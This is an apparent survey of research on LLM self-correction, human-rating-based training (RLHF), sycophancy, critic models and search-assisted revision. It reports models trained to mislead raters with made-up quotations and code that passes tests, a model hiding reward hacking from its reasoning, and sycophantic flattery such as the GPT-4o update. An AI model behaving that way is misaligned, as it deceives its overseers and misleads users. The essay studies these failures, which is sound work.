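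The derivation assumes that b, the chance of spoiling a right answer, and c, the chance of fixing a wrong one, stay the same from round to round. It also assumes that the chance of a change depends only on whether the current answer is right, not on how many times the model has already considered the question. Both assumptions are doubtful. The model tends to fix easy mistakes first, so c should fall as the harder ones remain. Right answers that survive one challenge may be more likely to survive the next, so b should fall too. The limit shows whether repeated revision is pushing accuracy up or down, but it is a poor estimate of accuracy after ten rounds.

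### Newer tests of unaided revision

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results on CorrectBench, a benchmark it introduced. Self-Refine raised the average accuracy of several models, mostly released in 2024. Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K, from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH, a harder set of problems, and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. But Reflexion, which normally uses outside tools, lowered the GSM8K score by 18.8 points when it had to work without them.

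I am wary of the largest gain. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a starting score below that may reflect a problem with the first prompt or with how the software read the answers. Each test also had only about 100 questions. On GSM8K, models asked to reason step by step scored 92.0% without any revision, slightly more than with Self-Refine. But the same request lowered scores on MATH and GPQA, so this kind of prompting doesn't explain all of the improvement. DeepSeek-V3, whose training already included patterns of checking and reflection from a reasoning model, gained little from any of the added methods.

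Stronger models may fix a smaller share of their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked each to recheck the answers it had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate at 94.0%, fixed 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 (66.4% accurate) fixed 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku (70.4%) fixed 29.1%. Li suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are "deeper". Most of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, while DeepSeek's more often came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic. However, the models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek corrected only five of 30. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, so the three models' underlying rates may not differ.

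Even if all the models fixed errors at the same rate, a more accurate model would have less to gain because it has fewer errors to fix. DeepSeek fixed five answers, so breaking six of its 470 right ones would have produced a net loss. GPT-3.5 fixed 45 and could have broken 44 of its 332 right answers and still come out ahead. Li tested revision only on wrong answers, so we don't know how many right answers it would have broken.

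Noticing an error and fixing it turned out to be fairly separate skills. When asked to judge its answers, Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10.1% of the wrong ones, but it fixed nearly three times as many when asked to check and correct them. Solving the problem again can produce the right answer even when the model hasn't spotted the error.

### Errors in the model's own words

A model can fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because nothing prompts it to use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by testing a model on the same error in two places. The wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently had the knowledge it needed.

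The blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

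Tsui planted these errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often models miss mistakes in normal use. When models were shown their own uncorrected mistakes as outside text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They therefore had the knowledge to fix at least that share. The rest may be errors they couldn't have fixed in either case. In the ibuprofen example, a model that had learned only the old 30-week limit would have no reason to object to it, whoever wrote it.

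Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. However, every test item contained an error, so the result measures how often "Wait" leads a model to correct a wrong answer (c in the one-round formula), but not how often it would lead a model to abandon a right one (b).

Tsui also looked for a cause inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their activations, the numbers they compute while processing text, differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting the activations towards the "user" pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work differently.

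If the position of the text matters, reviewing it in a new conversation should help. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and had the model review them under several conditions. The reviews were scored on F1, which combines the share of reported faults that were planted errors with the share of planted errors found. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session, a statistically significant difference.

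A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh one. Song first reported a clear advantage for the fresh session here too, but later excluded one run because its records were unreliable. The evidence for using a fresh session is therefore stronger for a second review than for a first. Neither review was thorough. The fresh one found an average of 1.4 of the five planted errors, and more than two thirds of the faults it reported matched none of them, although some may have been real problems that Song hadn't planted.

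### When the feedback is perfect

Better feedback doesn't guarantee better revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's criticism of its own text with a program that correctly listed every remaining fault. The tasks had rules that software can check, such as writing an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases, or putting particular words in particular positions. The program might report that a draft was 12 words too long and lacked one required phrase. Each of 19 models could revise its text up to eight times.

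Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. The best models could use exact feedback almost perfectly on these tasks, but size alone didn't explain the differences. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the much larger Qwen3 32B. Better first drafts didn't explain the gaps either. When Llama and three other small models started from identical drafts on the exact-length tasks, Llama's success rate was at least 42 percentage points higher in every comparison.

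Depending on the type of task, between 79% and 90% of failed attempts repeated an entire earlier draft word for word. Models that had already repeated themselves were also much less likely to succeed later, which is further reason to doubt that c stays constant from round to round. For two small models stuck in this way, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation and kept only the task, the current draft and the feedback. The models then produced a new draft 42 and 49 percentage points more often, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points. In other tests, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

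### Training a model to correct itself

Most training examples show polished answers, so models are rarely trained on text in which someone makes a mistake and corrects it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several training collections. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%. Hardly any of the examples were about maths, but the model also improved on maths problems, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of rechecking its work.

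Reinforcement learning can teach this habit without written examples. The model tries many problems, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this to pairs of attempts at the same problem. Rewarding only the final answer could teach a model to do its best the first time and then leave the answer alone. SCoRe therefore adds a bonus when the second attempt corrects a wrong answer and a penalty when it makes a correct answer wrong, so the training acts on both c and b.

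Reasoning models now do much of this checking unprompted. In Tsui's tests they had little or no blind spot, and several of them most often responded to a planted error by starting with a word like "Wait". DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 56.7% of the time after an error in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 achieved without help. A separate instruction to check the answer adds less when the model has already checked it while reasoning.

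This training relies heavily on problems with answers that a computer can check, and much professional work has no such answers. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both. None met the staff standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. These results don't show how much of the shortfall better self-correction would remove.

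## What do human ratings teach a model, and when do they mislead it?

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask people to judge it. Raters can see whether an answer is polite, follows the instructions or openly breaks a rule. They are worse at judging claims they don't have time to check, and they tend to trust confident wording. Training then makes the model produce more of whatever the raters rewarded, including errors they missed.

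### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a score r. It treats the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

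If A scores 2 and B scores 1, raters should pick A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters pick A in 55% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those the raters compared, so when developers train the language model to earn higher scores, they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training tries to maximise

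$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here E[r] is the average score of the model's answers. KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities, π, have moved from the starting model's, π₀, and is zero if they are identical. The number β sets how much drift costs. For any two answers, the model that maximises this quantity has the odds

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

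Suppose answer A states confidently that ibuprofen is fine until week 30 of pregnancy, and answer B advises the woman to avoid it. The raters don't know that the advice has changed, and 55% of them prefer A. The starting model gives the two answers equally often. If β is 1, the trained model gives A 55% of the time, matching the raters. A smaller β weakens the penalty and amplifies the raters' slight preference, so the model gives A 88% of the time if β is 0.1 and 98% if it is 0.05.

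Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, but it pushes the model in this direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly explains that models agree with users too readily because biased comparisons produce a biased reward, and training on that reward exaggerates the bias. It proposes a change to training that stops this agreement from rising and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

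### What raters notice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and distortions of the source material also lowered it, but much less. Harmful content and bad grammar were too rare for the study to measure their effect.

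Raters were good at judging problems that were easy to see. When the researchers included a text that answered a different request, raters scored it lower than the text it was paired with more than 97% of the time. They also agreed closely on whether a text was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed less on factual errors (0.64), which take more work to check. Raters marked the misplaced texts as less factual as well as irrelevant, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

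The team then varied the tone by using hidden instructions that told the models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. The researchers checked a sample of the texts and compared their error counts with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts with the ordinary tone, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their counts are not a neutral standard, but the gap fits the other results. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

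A reward model fitted to such ratings would tend to score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2 13B, which sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. It was the only model in their tone experiment trained with full RLHF, but the models differed in many other ways too, so this comparison can't show that RLHF was the cause.

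### More convincing without being more correct

Raters' mistakes matter more once a model is trained on their ratings, because training pushes the model toward answers that raters will accept, including wrong ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after its training.

In one task, Llama 2 7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots and pick the better one. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model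 wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The team had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for programs, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The table shows what happened to the raters. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

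| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second row, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than chance on a choice between two options. They tried as hard as they had before training. Readers still used the full three minutes, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

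The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. For one wrong answer about academic publishing, it made up quotations full of statistics, and the rater wrote that the statistics supported the answer. Its programs became harder to read, so the students depended more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

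When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small, and the raters had three minutes, which is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) carefully. Raters with more time would presumably catch more errors, but most comparisons used in training also come from people in a hurry.

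Training can also teach a model to hide a fault. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

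### Do ratings make models sycophantic?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found that all five were sycophantic. In existing comparisons, they found that human raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

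Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, though, and a simple count of agreement doesn't distinguish it from agreeing with a user who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On 99 test items, the judge matched expert verdicts 92.9% of the time. The team at Meta applied the judge to three public collections of human comparisons. The gap in the last column is the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

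| Collection | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters' preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is on valid claims. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. The choice of raters and their instructions can evidently change what a model learns. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model trained on a collection full of valid claims could learn that agreement in general earns a reward, even if every rating was sensible.

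Even a weak leaning may do harm. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which is further from an even split than the 55% in the ibuprofen example. Some of those answers deserved to win or won for other reasons, so the 59% can't go directly into the formula as a measure of bias.

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, showed how far this can go. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

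OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why a ChatGPT update made the model sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users also went well, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

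The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which partly repeated the training signal. If people tend to reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree with them will also do well in a trial based on their approval.

Human ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Most developers put a model through instruction tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, before training it on preferences. The table gives sycophancy scores, as percentages, after each of these two stages.

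| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in another four. Most of the sycophancy was present before this training. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on OLMo's opinion test, came from a further stage that rewards answers a computer can verify.

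Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that generally made the models more sycophantic when strengthened, and measured how strongly each training text produced it. Instruction data and preference data scored about the same on average in two of the three models, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples. Even so, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones in all three model families, so the comparisons favoured sycophancy to some extent.

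These results don't rule out human ratings as a source of sycophancy. Much of the instruction data came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so it could have carried over sycophancy those models learned from raters. OLMo and Tülu also used direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model and may behave differently from full RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting evidence from a study of 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, although that term can cover instruction tuning as well as preference training.

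Information supplied with the question also matters. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Better ratings would therefore remove only part of this agreement.

### Helping raters find faults

Raters miss errors that take effort to find, so one remedy is to reduce that effort. WebGPT showed its raters the sources behind each answer. Another approach is to train a model to write critiques, so the rater only has to decide whether each alleged fault is real.

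Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether critiques written by a model help raters find faults in summaries of stories and articles. One critique corrected a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. Raters listed as many faults as they could find in each summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. With the critiques, they found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. Many of the additional faults were minor, but raters also found more serious ones. They found at least one fault in 54% of the model's own summaries without the critiques and in 78% with them.

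More criticism could simply mean that raters accepted whatever the model suggested. To check, the team asked people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the raters' other criticisms were valid. The valid share hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

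Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to find bugs in programs (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded the changes. They favoured bugs that an existing critic missed at least some of the time. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the team used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could see at once which critiques had found it, which made their rankings more consistent.

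CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although they had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues don't claim it beat the best human reviewers. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software involved well enough.

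It also reported bugs that didn't exist and raised trivial complaints, much more often than people did. Finding more and inventing less pull against each other, since a longer list is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The team controlled the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of faults listed}$$

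Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and lists three faults, another scores 1.4 and lists five, and each fault adds λ to the score. The first critique wins by 2.3 to 1.9 if λ is 0.1, but the second wins by 3.9 to 3.5 if λ is 0.5. The team couldn't establish which value of λ would produce the best training data.

People reviewing code with CriticGPT balanced completeness against invented bugs better than the model could alone. They started from its critique, often deleted some of its comments and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented bugs, and much more complete than those of people working alone, who invented the fewest. Pairing a person with CriticGPT is therefore the better choice when missing a bug would be serious, but a rater who is easily persuaded may do more harm with a critic than without one.

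The critic also found faults in data that OpenAI had already used. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and the critique may have swayed the second rater. Still, a single approving rating is weak evidence that an answer has no serious faults.

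McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether better ratings lead to a better model. Training one model with critic-assisted ratings and another without would have been too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would improve the model. They acknowledge that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases but add its own, and training would amplify any consistent bias, new or old.

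The same risk applies when a model replaces the rater and grades answers against a written list of criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a model judge favour agreement. They trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised these values and, for comparison, with criteria that played them down. Emphasising the values produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. The effect is modest, and values picked at random pushed the model in either direction, but the increase did not depend on human raters preferring flattery.

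## Does revision work better when the model can look things up?

It usually does. The clearest evidence comes from Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 revision method that researchers have tested with and without search. The model writes a draft, lists questions to test its claims, answers them separately from the draft, and rewrites the draft to fit the answers. For the ibuprofen draft, one question might be "Until which week of pregnancy can women take ibuprofen?" Answering it separately should stop the model from copying the draft. But a model that learned the old 30-week limit will probably repeat it, because the original method doesn't include search.

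In *SERC*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) had two small open models write biographies and correct them in this way. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into short claims and checks each one against a reference collection. Without search, revision lowered the share of supported claims from 59.8% to 55.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 48.5% to 46.3% for Qwen2.5 14B. With search, revision raised the shares to 72.7% and 74.3%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama answered 50% correctly at first, 47.5% after revising from memory and 75% after revising with search.

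Search results also help a model that never revises, so these gains might come entirely from the search. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists a biography score of 71.2% for a 65-billion-parameter model using Chain-of-Verification without search. Llama 2 7B, about a ninth of the size, scored 78.0% when it read retrieved passages before writing. A revision step is therefore worth adding only if it beats ordinary RAG, and Kim and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

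### Checking a finished draft

*RARR* (Gao, Pasupat and colleagues, 2022) checks a draft in a separate step after it is written. A model turns the draft into questions that cover its claims, searches the web for each question, and compares the results with the draft. It edits the draft only where the evidence disagrees, changing as little as possible. In tests on several models and kinds of text, Gao and colleagues found that the edited drafts had much better support and kept far more of the original than earlier editing methods did.

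CRITIC, from 2023, gives the model other tools as well. The model can search the web to check a fact or run a program to check a calculation. It uses these tools to check its current answer, writes a critique based on the result and revises the answer. It can then repeat the cycle.

Kim and colleagues' method, SERC, adds a check on the subject of the draft. If the search results are about a different person than the draft, the model starts again from those results. Otherwise it splits each sentence into separate facts and runs one search per sentence. It corrects facts that the evidence contradicts and deletes those it can't find there. It then rewrites each sentence from the corrected facts without seeing the old sentence, so that the old errors don't return.

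The check on the subject prevents revisions that correct one error but keep others that follow from it. In one draft, Llama described Fernando da Costa Novaes, a Brazilian ornithologist, as a footballer. When the team left out the check, the model corrected his profession but kept his football career, producing "a Brazilian ornithologist and former attacking midfielder".

The table gives Llama's results on the biographies. The numbers of supported and unsupported claims are estimates based on multiplying the average number of claims by the average share supported. The number of tokens largely determines the cost.

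| Method | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 59.8% | 14.3 | 9.6 | – |
| Chain-of-Verification, no search | 55.5% | 9.6 | 7.7 | – |
| Chain-of-Verification with search | 72.7% | 12.9 | 4.8 | 21,994 |
| RARR | 80.0% | 18.4 | 4.6 | 29,658 |
| SERC | 85.7% | 15.9 | 2.7 | 39,492 |

Chain-of-Verification with search raised the percentage of supported claims mostly by removing claims, and its biographies contained fewer supported claims than the first drafts. RARR added about four supported claims and removed five unsupported ones. SERC left the fewest errors but also fewer supported claims than RARR, so the better choice for Llama depends on whether a false claim does more harm than a missing one. With Qwen, SERC left fewer errors and more supported claims than RARR.

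SERC also depends on search. On 20 biographies, running it without search lowered Llama's score from 68.3% to 67.0% and Qwen's from 54.3% to 53.7%. In another small test, the team gave every fact its own search, which helped Qwen much more than Llama. Qwen's score rose from 50.5% to 81.3%. Llama's rose only from 65.7% to 70.0%, while using 72,634 tokens per biography, and its average biography shrank from 23.6 claims to 14.5.

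### Letting the model decide when to search

Checking every claim wastes searches on claims the model can already get right. Self-RAG trains the model to predict, as it writes, whether a search would help. Asai and colleagues added special marks to the model's vocabulary, which it produces in the same way as words. One mark triggers a search, and others indicate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence, and how useful the answer is on a scale from 1 to 5.

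Before each sentence, the model computes the probability of the search mark. If this exceeds a threshold, normally 0.2, the system retrieves several passages. The model writes a candidate sentence from each passage and scores every candidate:

$$\text{score} = p + w_{\text{rel}}\,s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\,s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\,s_{\text{use}}$$

Here p is the probability of the sentence itself. Each s is the probability of the best grade in its category: relevant, fully supported, or 5 out of 5 for usefulness. The default weights w are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. Suppose one candidate has p = 0.5, relevance 0.9, support 0.3 and usefulness 0.8, for a total of 2.1. Another has p = 0.3 and support 0.8, with the same relevance and usefulness, for a total of 2.4. The second sentence scores higher because it is better supported, even though the model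 gives it a lower probability.

Self-RAG chooses among alternatives as it generates text and never rewrites a finished draft. Its support grade reflects only whether the retrieved passage supports a claim, so a claim copied from an outdated leaflet should still get the top grade.

GPT-4 supplied the first examples of these grades, and a smaller model learned to imitate them. The smaller model then added grades to 150,000 training examples, so this training needed no human ratings.

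The fairest comparison for Self-RAG is with a version of Llama 2 7B trained on the same questions and answers but without the marks, and given retrieved passages when tested. Self-RAG scored 54.9% against 48.7% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, and 72.4% against 64.3% on health claims. On questions needing long answers, Self-RAG was slightly less correct (30.0 against 31.0) but had far better citations, with precision of 66.9% against 5.0% and recall of 67.8% against 7.5%. The comparison model had never trained on passages, which probably explains much of the citation gap. ChatGPT, given the same passages, had citation precision of 65.1% and recall of 76.6%.

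### Rejecting poor passages before writing

Corrective RAG, from 2024, needs no retraining of the model that writes. It places a separate grader between the search and the model. According to Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, the grader gives each passage a score from −1 to 1, and on PopQA the system then follows three rules:

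- If at least one passage scores above 0.59, the system accepts the set, cuts the passages into short strips and discards the irrelevant ones.
- If every passage scores below −0.99, it discards them all and searches the web.
- In any other case, it combines the trimmed passages with results from a web search.

A new search therefore depends on how the passages look before the model has written anything. The system doesn't check the answer afterwards.

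The original system answered 54.9% of the PopQA questions correctly with Llama 2 7B. In March 2026, Yalavarthi rebuilt it with free components, using the same grader but a different model, Phi-3-mini, to write the answers. The rebuilt version scored 54.4%, compared with 51.4% for ordinary RAG. It had no web search, and the model answered from memory when the grader rejected every passage, so the improvement must have come from something other than new searches. Better filtering may explain it, but the rebuilt version could also use text from several passages, while ordinary RAG received only the top one.

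Yalavarthi then added a Wikipedia search for the doubtful cases, and the overall score fell to 53.2%. Accuracy on the 379 doubtful questions rose from 19.3% to 23.0%, or about 14 more right answers. But the total number of right answers fell by about 17, so there were roughly 30 fewer on the other questions. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for part of the drop.

The grader also seems to judge whether names match, which is narrower than relevance. Yalavarthi measured how much each word contributed to the score in nine examples. In a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score when the accompanying article was about him and lowered it when the passage was about mitochondria. A correct passage about who directed *Titanic* got a low score, possibly because film titles were rare in the grader's training. Nine examples can't establish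 a general rule, but a reliance on matching names would explain why the grader put 88.3% of a set of school science questions in the doubtful group. On those questions, correction raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 85.2%.

A passage can match the name in a question without containing the answer. On PopQA's 40 questions about people's religion, the grader usually accepted the passages, but the system answered only 5% correctly.

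### Better passages or better checking?

*Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that makes it possible to compare the value of choosing passages with the value of checking what the model writes from them. The system first groups passages that have nearly the same content and takes at most one from each group, which leaves room in the prompt for different evidence. The model then tries several ways of continuing its answer and can search again when it is uncertain. A smaller model judges whether the passages support or contradict each sentence, and the system concentrates on the continuations with the best scores.

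The team tested each half of the system separately with Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

| Version | Exactly right answers | Citation precision | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 25.8% | 52% | 15% |
| Better choice of passages only | 34.5% | 58% | 13% |
| Checking during writing only | 31.2% | 82% | 6% |
| Both | 37.1% | 85% | 4% |

Choosing better passages improved accuracy more than checking did, but checking had the larger effect on citations. The citation result is partly circular because the same small model guided the writing and later scored it. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, and they show that checking improves accuracy even when the passages are already good.

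In the same comparison, the older designs Corrective RAG and Self-RAG averaged 34.3% and 32.2%. Ordinary RAG also scored 34.3% with one change, reordering the passages to avoid repetition. Developers could try that change before adding a grader or retraining the model.

### What to do with an unsupported claim

Once a check finds a claim that the sources don't support, the system can delete it, replace it with words from the source or rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares these options on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. In one answer, a claim included the date of a woman's arrest and the 15-year prison term she could face, but the source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed both details, while replacing or rewriting it removed only the date.

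Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained anything unsupported.

| Repair | Claims kept | Still faulty, according to Qwen | According to Llama | According to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

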